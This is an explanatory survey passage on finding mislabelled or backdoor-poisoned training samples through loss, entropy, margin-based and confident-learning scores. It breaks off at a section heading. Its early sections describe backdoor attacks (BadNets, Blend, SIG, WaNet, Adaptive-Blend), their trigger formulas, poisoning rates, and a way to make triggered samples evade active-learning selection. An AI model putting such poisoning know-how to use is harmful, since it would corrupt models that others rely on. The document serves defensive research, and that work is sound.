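# Detecting poisoned or mislabelled training samples through training loss and active learning

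## Wrong labels, backdoors, and the two scores used to find them

An image classifier learns from a training set of samples, each pairing an image with a label that names its class. Training sets commonly hold tens of thousands to millions of samples, and whoever trains the model has rarely looked at all of them. Some samples are mislabelled or poisoned. A mislabelled sample has a wrong label by accident, for example because an annotator misread a blurred digit or a script took the wrong word from a caption. A poisoned sample is one that an attacker has altered or added to change what the trained model does.

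Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input carries the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a detector of US traffic signs. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker, which was the trigger. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed close to that of a detector trained without the backdoor. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their backdoors raised the error on ordinary digits by at most 0.17 percentage points, so testing such a model on clean images does not reveal the backdoor.

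One family of defences is therefore based on how the model learns each sample, and relies mainly on two scores. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the sample's given label. The predictive entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, whatever the label. The two are easy to confuse, but on bad samples one can be high while the other is low.

### Changed labels and unchanged labels

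In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes an image from another class, adds the trigger and changes the label to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to predict for triggered inputs. Ying and Wu (2023) call this a poison-label attack in *DLP*, a paper on an entropy-based defence. Such a sample is also mislabelled, but unlike an honest mistake, its wrong label can be predicted from the trigger.

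In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so an annotator who checks the labels finds nothing to correct. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that this is harder than an attack with false labels. A network can fit false labels only by using the trigger, but the ordinary content of a correctly labelled image already predicts its label, so the network does not need to rely much on the trigger.

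This requires the attacker to poison more images. Barni and colleagues altered 20% of the training images of one target digit in MNIST, and the model then classified between 23% and 77% of triggered test digits as the target, depending on the digit chosen. With 40% altered, the range was 69% to 91%. Below 20%, the attack weakened rapidly. These poisoning rates are percentages of the target class alone. MNIST has ten classes of similar size, so 20% of one class is only about 2% of the training set. Poisoning rates from different papers need the same conversion before they can be compared.

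BadNets, the oldest of a handful of attacks that recur as benchmarks, overwrites a few fixed pixels with a bright dot or patch and changes the label. Most later experiments assign every triggered input to one class (all-to-one), but Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all version, in which a triggered digit *i* is labelled *i* + 1.

Blend comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. It spreads the trigger over the whole image by mixing, pixel by pixel:

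x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

Here x is the original image, k is the trigger pattern (such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise), and α is the trigger's opacity. The attacker can keep α low in the training data, which someone might inspect, and raise it at test time.

SIG, the clean-label attack of Barni and colleagues, usually adds faint vertical stripes to an image. Their brightness follows a sine wave, v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf/m), where j is the pixel column, m the number of columns, f the number of waves and Δ the strength.

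*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image very slightly instead of adding a pattern, moving its pixels along a smooth displacement field that is the same for every poisoned image. Networks tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping, so Nguyen and Tran also trained on images with other, random warps and correct labels. That version assumes the attacker controls the training process as well as the data.

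Adaptive-Blend, from *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), cuts the Blend pattern into 16 pieces and puts a random half of them into each poisoned image, at an opacity of 0.15 rather than the 0.2 used at test time. Low-frequency attacks use a trigger made only of gradual changes in brightness across the image.

### Loss, entropy and their relatives

For an input x, a classifier with K classes outputs probabilities p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1. If the sample's given label is y, its training loss is the cross-entropy

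loss(x, y) = −log p_y

The loss is 0 when the model gives the label probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities and no label:

H(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has the same share.

Entropy is the average of the losses a sample would have under each possible label, weighted by the probability the model gives to that label. When the model gives the sample's assigned label a high probability, loss and entropy both tend to be small. When it gives that label almost no probability, the loss can be very large while the entropy stays small.

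Ying and Wu compute entropy with base-2 logarithms, whereas the figures below use natural logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every value by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking, but a threshold copied between papers that use different bases has to be converted.

Two other common scores also ignore the label. The margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest probabilities, and a small margin means an uncertain prediction. Least confidence can be written as 1 minus the largest probability, so a higher score means more uncertainty. Entropy, margin and least confidence all rank inputs the same way when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give a margin of zero and an entropy of 0.69, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a margin of 0.10 and an entropy of 1.09. The first input is more uncertain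 by margin, but the second is more uncertain by entropy and least confidence.

### The active learning loop

Entropy, margin and least confidence are borrowed from active learning, a way to reduce annotation. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard loop, which starts with a small labelled set, a large unlabelled pool and a model trained on the labelled set. A formula called the acquisition function scores every item in the pool from the model's outputs. An oracle, usually a human annotator, labels the top-ranked items. Those items join the labelled set, the model trains again, and the updated model rescores the pool. The loop stops when the labelling budget runs out or the model no longer improves. In the paper's experiments, each round selected 1% of the pool, up to a total of 10%.

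Unlike the unlabelled pool used in active learning, a suspect training set already has a label for every sample, but the defender doesn't know which labels to trust. Ying and Wu rank the samples by entropy as if they were unlabelled, while other methods keep the given labels and use the loss. The defender wants to find poisoned or mislabelled samples, whereas active learning looks for the samples the model would learn most from, and these may not be the same.

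### Simple patterns first, exceptions later

Either score can expose a bad sample only if the model responds to it differently from a good one, at least for a while. The classic evidence that this happens with wrong labels comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). Researchers already knew that a large network can fit entirely random training labels, which it can only do by memorising. Arpit and colleagues studied the order in which a network learns when real and random labels are mixed.

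The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random labels on between 20% and 80% of the training samples. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network reached high accuracy on its training set, then fell as training accuracy kept rising. The network first learned the regularities that most samples share and only later fitted the labels that contradict them. In between, a sample with a random label tends to have a high loss.

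In another experiment, they trained a network for a single epoch (one pass through the data) 100 times, each time from a new random start. With real data, many samples were classified correctly in nearly all the runs or misclassified in nearly all of them. With random data, the samples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. Difficulty on real data is therefore partly a property of the sample, so a score that ranks samples by difficulty doesn't just reflect the accidents of one training run.

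How long the useful interval lasts depends on the set-up. In the same paper, larger networks needed fewer epochs to fit noisy data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed memorisation considerably without hurting accuracy on real images. An epoch at which wrong labels stand out in one experiment may therefore be too late in another. Random labels also may not closely resemble real mistakes. People confuse a 4 with a 9 far more often than with a 0, and a network could learn such a pattern of errors.

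Later work accepts this observation and adds some theory. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that the early experiments lacked a rigorous explanation, and points to deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. These networks learn the strongest correlations between input and output first and memorise noise late. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites the early learning of general concepts as an established result.

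A network also has to memorise the many correctly labelled samples with features that occur only once in the training set. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reviews research on these samples, which are called the long tail of a dataset. A photograph of a rare breed of dog can have a high loss for the same reason as a cat labelled "dog", and a filter that removes everything with a high loss removes both.

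Backdoored samples also have labels that don't match what the images show, but they all share the same trigger and the same label. A fixed patch that always goes with one label is about as simple a pattern as a network can learn, so many backdoors are learned early in training, though some are learned slowly.

### Three samples, two rankings

An example with invented numbers shows what each score detects. A three-class classifier is partway through training and has learned the broad patterns but not yet memorised the exceptions. The ordinary sample is a somewhat ambiguous image with a correct label. The mislabelled sample is a clear image of class 1 that an annotator labelled as class 3. The triggered sample carries a patch that the model already associates with class 1, the attacker's target.

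| Sample | Probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Given label | Training loss | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mislabelled | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 3 | 3.91 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Triggered | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.985 | 0.01 |

For the mislabelled sample, the loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91 because the model assigns the labelled class a probability of only 0.02. If the annotator had written 1, the loss would be −ln 0.90 = 0.11. The entropy is 0.38 in both cases because it does not depend on the label.

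The mislabelled sample has the highest loss of the three, and the backdoored sample has the lowest. A defender who removes the samples with the highest loss therefore catches the wrong label but keeps the backdoor, while removing those with the lowest loss does the reverse. Both bad samples have lower entropy than the ordinary one, so entropy alone cannot distinguish a labelling mistake from an attack. The usual active learning rule, which sends the most uncertain sample to the oracle, would use its labelling budget on the only sound sample.

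Reading loss and entropy together helps find wrong labels, but not backdoors. High loss with low entropy means that the model strongly favours a class other than the given one, which is a good reason to recheck the label. A triggered sample produces low loss with low entropy, but so does an easy, correctly labelled photograph. With only one snapshot of the model, the defender can't tell the two apart and has to look at how early the loss fell or test the sample further.

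The values in the table also depend on the stage of training. Late in training, the network has memorised the wrong label too, so class 3 gets most of the probability and the mislabelled sample looks like any other that the model has fitted. Poisoned samples tend to have low entropy, but not always. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), a defence that chooses a clean subset of the data to train on, starts from the observation that poisoned samples have lower prediction uncertainty than benign ones. But Zhi and colleagues, whose attacker can see the model's parameters, searched for high-entropy variants of triggered images so that active learning would select them.

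### Measuring a detector and measuring a defence

Studies in this field report two pairs of measures. The first pair, precision and recall, describes how well a detector flags bad samples. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad samples that the detector flags. Accuracy would be uninformative here because bad samples are rare. If 5% of a training set is poisoned, a detector that flags nothing still classifies 95% of the samples correctly.

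The second pair describes the final model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs. A useful defence brings attack success rate close to zero with little loss of clean accuracy.

Papers compute attack success rates differently. For MNIST, Barni and colleagues averaged over all the digits except the target. For traffic signs, they averaged over only the seven classes on which the attack worked best, which raises the reported rate. Chen and colleagues, who attacked face recognition, counted a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85, which lowers the rate. Including test images that already belong to the target class also inflates the rate, since with ten classes of equal size even a model without a backdoor would score about 10%.

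A detector can have high precision and recall and still leave a working backdoor, because the attacker may not need many samples. If 2,500 of 50,000 training samples are poisoned, and a detector flags 2,500 samples of which 2,375 are poisoned, precision and recall are both 95%, but 125 poisoned samples remain. Chen and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 80% with 115 blended images in a training set of about 600,000.

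That comparison needs some care because the poisoned samples may be very different shares of their target classes. The face recognition data covered 1,283 people, with roughly 470 images each, so 115 poisoned images may have made up about a fifth of the target person's images. In a set with ten equal classes, the 125 poisoned samples left are between 2% and 3% of the target class. The face recognition result doesn't prove that those 125 would be enough to keep the backdoor working, but it does mean a recall of 95% doesn't guarantee the backdoor is gone. The only way to find out is to train on the remaining data and test whether the backdoor still works.

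The other reason is that many detectors need a model that has already trained on the poisoned data, and by then the backdoor is in the model's weights. Ying and Wu point out that identifying the poisoned samples at that stage doesn't change the model. Someone still has to retrain it without them or make it unlearn them. When Ying and Wu left the unlearning step out of their own method but kept the same filtering, the attack success rate hardly fell.

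In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a defender does not necessarily need to strictly separate poisoned samples from clean ones to end up with a clean model. They consider recent attacks whose triggers are so entangled with ordinary image features that the two kinds of sample are hard to separate.

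## High training loss as a sign of a wrong label

Most filters for mislabelled samples rely on the small-loss hypothesis, which holds that a sample whose training loss stays small probably has a correct label. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces the idea to memorisation experiments by Arpit and colleagues and calls it a cornerstone of algorithms for learning with wrong labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found that even a simple linear classifier, like the networks in those experiments, learns general patterns before it memorises wrong labels.

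A filter therefore needs a score, a cut-off, and a way to act before memorisation hides the difference in loss. Researchers usually test filters by taking a dataset such as CIFAR-10, treating its labels as correct, and changing a chosen share of them, called the noise rate. Under symmetric noise, a changed label is equally likely to become any other class. Under asymmetric noise, the new label depends on the true class, so that some birds are relabelled "dog" but never "truck". This is closer to human error and usually harder to filter.

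### Small losses in two networks

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Both receive the same batch of 128 samples. Each network computes the loss of every sample, selects those with the smallest losses and passes them to the other network, which updates its weights using only those samples.

The share of the batch that each network keeps in epoch T is

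R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is set to the noise rate. With 45% wrong labels, the networks keep almost the whole batch in the first epoch and 55% of it, about 70 samples, from the tenth epoch on. Early on, the networks have not begun to memorise, so wrong labels do little harm.

The exchange addresses a weakness of single networks that select their own training data. If such a network selects a mislabelled sample, training on it lowers that sample's loss and makes the network more likely to select it again. A second network makes partly different mistakes. Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with a version of MentorNet in which one network selects its own samples. On CIFAR-10, with 45% of labels changed to one fixed neighbouring class, test accuracy was 49.5% for ordinary training, 58.1% for MentorNet and 72.6% for Co-teaching. With 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching led MentorNet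 by only 3 points. With 20% symmetric noise, it scored lower than F-correction (82.3% against 84.6%), which estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class.

In these experiments τ was set to the true noise rate, which someone with a suspect dataset doesn't know. Han and colleagues suggest estimating it from a validation set, but their tests on MNIST show that a poor estimate can greatly reduce accuracy. With 45% of labels moved to the neighbouring class, accuracy was 87.6% when τ equalled the noise rate and 66.7% when it was half that. Accuracy rose to 97.9% at 1.25 times the noise rate, which means discarding 56% of each batch, then fell to 69.5% at 1.5 times.

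Co-teaching also selects samples afresh from every batch, so it doesn't produce a list of suspect labels. Repairing the dataset requires a lasting score for each sample.

### Two groups of losses

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, get such a score without knowing the noise rate. After each epoch they compute the loss of every training sample, scale the losses to lie between 0 and 1, and treat them as a mixture of two overlapping groups:

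p(ℓ) = λ₀ · p(ℓ | correct) + λ₁ · p(ℓ | wrong)

Here ℓ is the loss, and λ₀ and λ₁ are the sizes of the groups as shares of the dataset. Each group follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to ℓ^(α−1) · (1 − ℓ)^(β−1). Most correctly labelled samples have losses crowded near zero, and a beta curve can lean that way, whereas a Gaussian bell curve is symmetric. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation fits the curves by alternating two steps. It computes the probability that each sample belongs to each group, then refits both curves using those probabilities as weights. The probability that a sample's label is wrong is then

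w = λ₁ · p(ℓ | wrong) / p(ℓ)

A user could flag every sample with w above 0.5. Arazo and colleagues instead keep all the samples and train on a blended label, (1 − w) · given label + w · predicted label, so a more suspicious label counts for less. This slows memorisation of the wrong labels, which keeps the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled samples apart for longer. They also used mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels and has a similar effect.

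With both in place, the mixture's AUC on CIFAR-10 exceeded 0.98 at noise rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled sample ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Gaussian curves, the AUC at 80% noise was 0.94. Final accuracy at that rate was 86.6%, compared with 46.7% for mixup alone and 26.3% for ordinary training.

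Accuracy at "80% noise" depends heavily on how the new labels are drawn. In these experiments, Arazo and colleagues drew them from all ten classes, so about a tenth of the new labels were correct by chance and only 72% of all labels were wrong. When they excluded the true class, the same method's accuracy at 80% noise fell from about 87% to 46%, although a modified version reached 74%.

The mixture also depends on the losses forming two groups. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, the method reached a final accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, because the mixture sometimes treated correct labels as likely wrong. The method also had trouble with Clothing1M, a set of about a million clothing photographs labelled from search queries. A pretrained network fitted many wrong labels in a single epoch of fine-tuning, which Arazo and colleagues attribute to the structured errors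 and the small learning rate (the size of each weight update). The same problem could arise with text, where fine-tuning a pretrained model is standard. However, *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) applied the beta mixture to text classifiers, fitting it after a few warm-up epochs.

### The margin averaged over training

A score from one epoch depends on when someone takes it. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, record a margin in every epoch and average it:

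M = z_y − (largest z among the other classes)

The z values are logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities, and y is the given label. Unlike the margin in active learning, this margin depends on the given label, and it is negative when another class has a higher logit. The average of M over the epochs is the area under the margin, or AUM.

Suppose an image of a bird is labelled "dog". Training on that image raises its score for "dog", while training on correctly labelled birds raises its score for "bird". The second effect is stronger for most of training, so the AUM becomes strongly negative. In one CIFAR-10 example, the margins of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled sample crossed several times, but their running averages separated after a few epochs.

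A cut-off of zero can flag many correctly labelled samples. With 40% noise on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled samples had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead find the cut-off by deliberately mislabelling some samples. For N samples in c classes, they pick N/(c + 1) at random and assign them to an extra, made-up class. For the 45,000 CIFAR-10 images they trained on, that is about 4,090 threshold samples. The network can fit the made-up label only by memorising, so these samples should behave like mislabelled ones.

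The method flags every other sample whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUM. A second run uses different threshold samples, so that those from the first run can be checked too. Both runs stop before the first drop in the learning rate, before the network has converged and memorised the difficult samples. Together they take about as much compute as training one ordinary network.

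Pleiss and colleagues then removed the flagged samples, retrained and measured the test error. With symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and the same network throughout, the error rates (%) were:

| Training method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 | 83.4 |
| Loss mixture, without mixup | 20.6 | 31.2 | 43.6 | Diverged |
| Co-teaching | 11.2 | 13.5 | 19.3 | 80.7 |
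| AUM | 9.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 45.6 |
| Only the correctly labelled samples | 9.0 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 12.6 |

The loss mixture would probably do better with mixup, which Pleiss and colleagues left out to compare the filters rather than the data augmentation. Arazo and colleagues used mixup and a different network, and reported an error of about 6% at 20% noise. The table is good evidence that AUM beats a plain loss mixture on this kind of noise, but it doesn't show how the complete training methods rank.

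AUM also helped on web data. WebVision50 contains about 100,000 images from Google and Flickr, each labelled with the search query that returned it. AUM flagged 17.8% of them, and removing these reduced the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. The loss mixture raised the error to 25.8%. On the full Clothing1M set, AUM reduced the error from 33.5% to 29.6%. These experiments measure how well the retrained model performs, so they are only indirect evidence that the removed labels were wrong.

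### Confidence and variability in text

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, applied a similar idea to language tasks, using a pretrained language model called RoBERTa-large. They record the probability p that the model gives to the sample's given label after each of E epochs, and compute two numbers:

confidence = μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability = σ = √[((p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²) / E]

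Each p equals e^(−loss), so both numbers summarise the loss trajectory. Samples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Samples with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and the model keeps predicting another label for them. Samples with high variability are ambiguous, because the model keeps changing its prediction. Forgetting scores are also computed from each sample's record over training, and count how often a network starts to misclassify a sample it had classified correctly.

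Swayamdipta and colleagues expected wrong labels to be concentrated among the hard-to-learn samples. To test this, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a gap and two possible fillers, and retrained the model. They then trained a simple linear classifier to tell the flipped samples from the others. Using confidence alone, the classifier made no mistakes on a balanced test set. Using variability alone, its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 70%. But this was an easy test, because they flipped only samples that were originally easy for the model, and real annotators are more likely to mislabel difficult ones.

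When run on the original data to find errors, the same classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 samples in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged samples from each dataset without seeing the original labels. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged samples were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 4% of the unflagged ones. In WinoGrande the shares were 67% and 13%, but it is unclear where the 50 flagged samples came from, since the classifier had flagged only 31.

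Those percentages also imply that the classifier missed many bad samples. In SNLI, it found about 11,400 (76% of the 15,000 it flagged) and missed about 19,400 (4% of the remaining 485,000). The second figure is rough because the 4% comes from only two bad samples out of 50. A flag can be a strong reason to recheck a label even when the absence of one is weak evidence that the label is right.

### A threshold for each class

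In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) score each sample only with a model that did not train on it, which avoids direct memorisation. They split the data into four parts, train on three and predict labels for the fourth, then rotate until every sample has out-of-sample probabilities.

The cut-off for class j is the average probability of j among the samples that carry the label j:

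t_j = average of p_j over all samples labelled j

A sample labelled i counts as a likely member of class j if its probability p_j is at least the threshold t_j. If it meets several thresholds, the method picks the class with the highest probability. The method flags the sample if the likely class differs from the given label.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox". An image labelled "fox" is flagged if the model gives it probabilities of 0.85 for dog and 0.10 for fox. It isn't flagged if the probabilities are 0.70 for dog and 0.25 for fox, even though dog is still the more likely class, because the model usually gives dogs a higher probability than 0.70. An image labelled "dog" needs a fox probability of only 0.6 to count as a probable fox. The separate thresholds compensate for a model that is more confident about some classes than others.

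The method also counts how many samples with each label appear to belong to every other class. After scaling, these counts estimate the total number of errors and show which classes people confuse. Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning can find every error exactly under certain conditions, mainly that errors depend only on the true class and not on the particular image, and that the model's probabilities are accurate enough to fall on the correct side of each threshold.

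Confident learning takes more compute than watching a single training run. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), which applies both confident learning and dataset cartography to three Russian text collections, notes that confident learning needs several models, while dataset cartography needs only one, though trained for more epochs.

### What people found among the flagged labels

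In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to look for natural label errors in ten well-known benchmarks. They audited each benchmark's test set, or the whole dataset if it had no test set. Five paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked each selected sample. Each worker saw the given label and the model's suggestion, and could choose either, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

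| Dataset | Content | Flagged samples checked | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 88% |
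| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% |

The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average across the datasets. The confirmed errors made up an average of 3.3% of the labels, from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw. These figures are lower bounds on the error rates because nobody checked the unflagged samples, so the audit measures precision but not recall.

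The confirmed errors are also not all clear mistakes. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, the workers agreed on the model's suggested label in 1,428 cases. In the rest, they judged that both labels applied or that neither did, or they could not agree. In IMDB, they agreed on the other label for only 173 of the 725 errors and reached no majority on the remaining 552. Many of these samples are ambiguous, and replacing their labels with the model's suggestions would not necessarily improve them.

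Precision is low on the cleanest datasets partly because they contain few wrong labels to find. In CIFAR-10, confident learning wrongly flagged 221 of roughly 9,950 labels that were correct, or at least not flagged by the workers, a false alarm rate of about 2%. If 4,000 of the 10,000 labels had been wrong, the same rate would have produced only about 130 false alarms, and a method that found all the errors would have had a precision of 97%. High precision in an experiment with many wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that a method will be precise on a carefully labelled dataset.

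### Hard samples and wrong labels

Unusual but correctly labelled samples cause many of the false alarms. In the audit, confident learning flagged a photograph of part of an old sewing machine and another, taken from inside an aeroplane, that showed little more than the plane's nose. Workers confirmed both labels. Out-of-sample prediction doesn't help here, because a model that has seen few similar images will also give a correct label a low probability.

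Pleiss and colleagues argue that AUM distinguishes difficult samples from mislabelled ones better than the loss does. In their illustration, the hard dogs had a high training loss, but the score for "dog" still rose above the scores for all other classes, so their AUM was positive. They also applied the filters to CIFAR-100 without adding noise. AUM removed 13% of the training images and lowered the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. INCV, a filter based on repeated cross-validation, removed 27% and raised the error to 38.2%.

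AUM evidently did less damage, but some of the 13% of images it removed were probably ambiguous or merely difficult rather than mislabelled. The audit confirmed errors in just under 6% of the CIFAR-100 test set. That figure is a lower bound and comes from a different set of images, but it is less than half of 13%. Average test error could also hide a loss of accuracy on rare kinds of image.

In text, difficult samples can be among the most useful. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only the hard-to-learn third of WinoGrande, it scored 77.9% on WinoGrande's validation set and 87.2% on a related test from another source. It scored 73.3% and 85.6% with a random third, and 79.7% and 86.0% with the full training set. Wrong labels are concentrated in the hard-to-learn group, but deleting all of it would have removed training data that was better than average. Swayamdipta and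 colleagues conclude that the flags can help people clean a dataset. When they removed the flagged samples from WinoGrande, accuracy barely changed.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the CIFAR-10 images flagged by confident learning did not match well with those whose labels human annotators were unsure about. Research on the problem continues, and *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) uses confident learning and AUM to test new loss functions.

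### Errors that follow a pattern

Random label flips are relatively easy to detect because they contradict each other. If 40% of birds get labels scattered over nine other classes, "bird" is still by far the most common label for a bird. But if that 40% are all labelled "dog", the network is trained on a consistent rule that holds 40% of the time.

AUM's cut-off works poorly in this situation. The network learns to give a bird about 60% for "bird" and 40% for "dog", whatever its label, so the mislabelled birds have fairly high margins. The threshold samples are spread over every kind of image and have much lower margins, which makes the cut-off too low to catch the mislabelled birds. Pleiss and colleagues found high precision and recall at 20% asymmetric noise, but recall fell at 30% and 40%. On CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, removing the flagged samples reduced the test error only from 43.7% to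 41.3%, while training with a robust loss function reached 16.0%. The loss mixtures had similarly low recall. Pleiss and colleagues expect such extreme noise to be uncommon in practice.

Human errors also depend on the individual image, since people tend to mislabel images that are misleading or unclear. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared them with synthetic errors at the same noise rate. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, which leaves less time to filter them out by their high loss. Human errors also violate the assumption in confident learning's proof that every image in a class is equally likely to get a given wrong label.

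In practice, confident learning can cope with some of this. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10, with both human and synthetic label errors, against a new audit that uses only the finished model. Confident learning had AUCs between 0.967 and 0.998, and the audit between 0.958 and 0.995. Confident learning did slightly better on the milder sets of human labels, and the audit did better at 60% symmetric noise. Between 92% and 97% of confident learning's flags were correct, but its estimate of the noise rate ranged from 70% to 101% of the true value. Confident learning also needed four extra training runs. Although it is the older method, it remains competitive on CIFAR-10, where most of these filters were developed.

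Results are less encouraging for object detection, where an annotation can be wrong because a box is missing or in the wrong place. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested filters for this task. All of them performed poorly on real errors that people had verified, in contrast to earlier results with synthetic noise.

A larger model does not necessarily detect such errors better. In the benchmark audit, Northcutt and colleagues found that higher-capacity networks reproduced the systematic errors in the labels more than smaller ones did. On the mislabelled test samples, the higher-capacity networks scored better than smaller ones against the original labels but worse against the corrected labels. A model that has learned the annotators' systematic errors will assign a low loss to those wrong labels, so a filter that flags high-loss samples will miss them.

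*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 labelled document images. The dataset's creators never specified the boundaries between some categories, so the same errors recur in the training, validation and test sets. A model trained on these labels learned the mistaken convention and assigned high confidence to the wrong labels. As a result, confident learning could not establish the error rate. The paper argues that AUM and ranking by the loss of a fine-tuned language model also assume that most labels are right, and the audit used human review instead.

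## Low training loss as a sign of a backdoor: Anti-Backdoor Learning and its successors

A filter that removes high-loss samples misses most backdoors, because a network often fits triggered samples before almost all others. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL; Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) therefore flags the samples with the lowest loss early in training as suspect, and later uses them to undo the model's learned response to the trigger.

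The attacker in this setting supplies poisoned data but can't otherwise influence training. The defender controls training but has no trusted samples and doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate. Most later defences of this kind use ABL as a baseline.

### Why a network learns triggers quickly

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, on each version. In all nine, the average loss fell faster for the poisoned samples than for the clean ones. For six attacks, including BadNets and Blend, the poisoned samples' loss was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for the other three, which were SIG and two attacks that tune their poisoned images to the network's internal features. The loss tended to fall faster for attacks with higher success rates, and for BadNets it also fell faster as the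 poisoning rate rose from 1% to 10%.

A network learns to recognise birds by finding what thousands of different photographs have in common, even though some of the birds are small, blurred or half hidden. A fixed trigger pairs the same pixels with the same label every time. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch of 128 images contains about 13 with the trigger, and these all change the weights in much the same direction.

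Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this fast drop in loss, because an attack with a hard-to-learn trigger either loses its effect or needs more poisoned samples. The slower drop for SIG, a clean-label attack, fits this explanation, since a network needs the trigger less when the labels are correct. CL, another clean-label attack, adds noise that makes the image's ordinary content less useful, and the network learned its samples within two epochs.

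Other experiments only partly support this finding. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found that the loss usually falls much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, especially at higher poisoning rates. But in some BadNets experiments, the loss on poisoned samples was no lower. Li and colleagues also mention a 2019 paper by Shen and Sanghavi in which networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training, and point out that it tested only simple BadNets attacks. Both exceptions involve the simplest type of trigger, yet in Li and colleagues' own BadNets experiment the loss collapsed within two epochs. Patch size and poisoning rate may explain the difference. Later work on whole loss curves addresses attacks that networks learn slowly.

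### Holding the losses near a threshold

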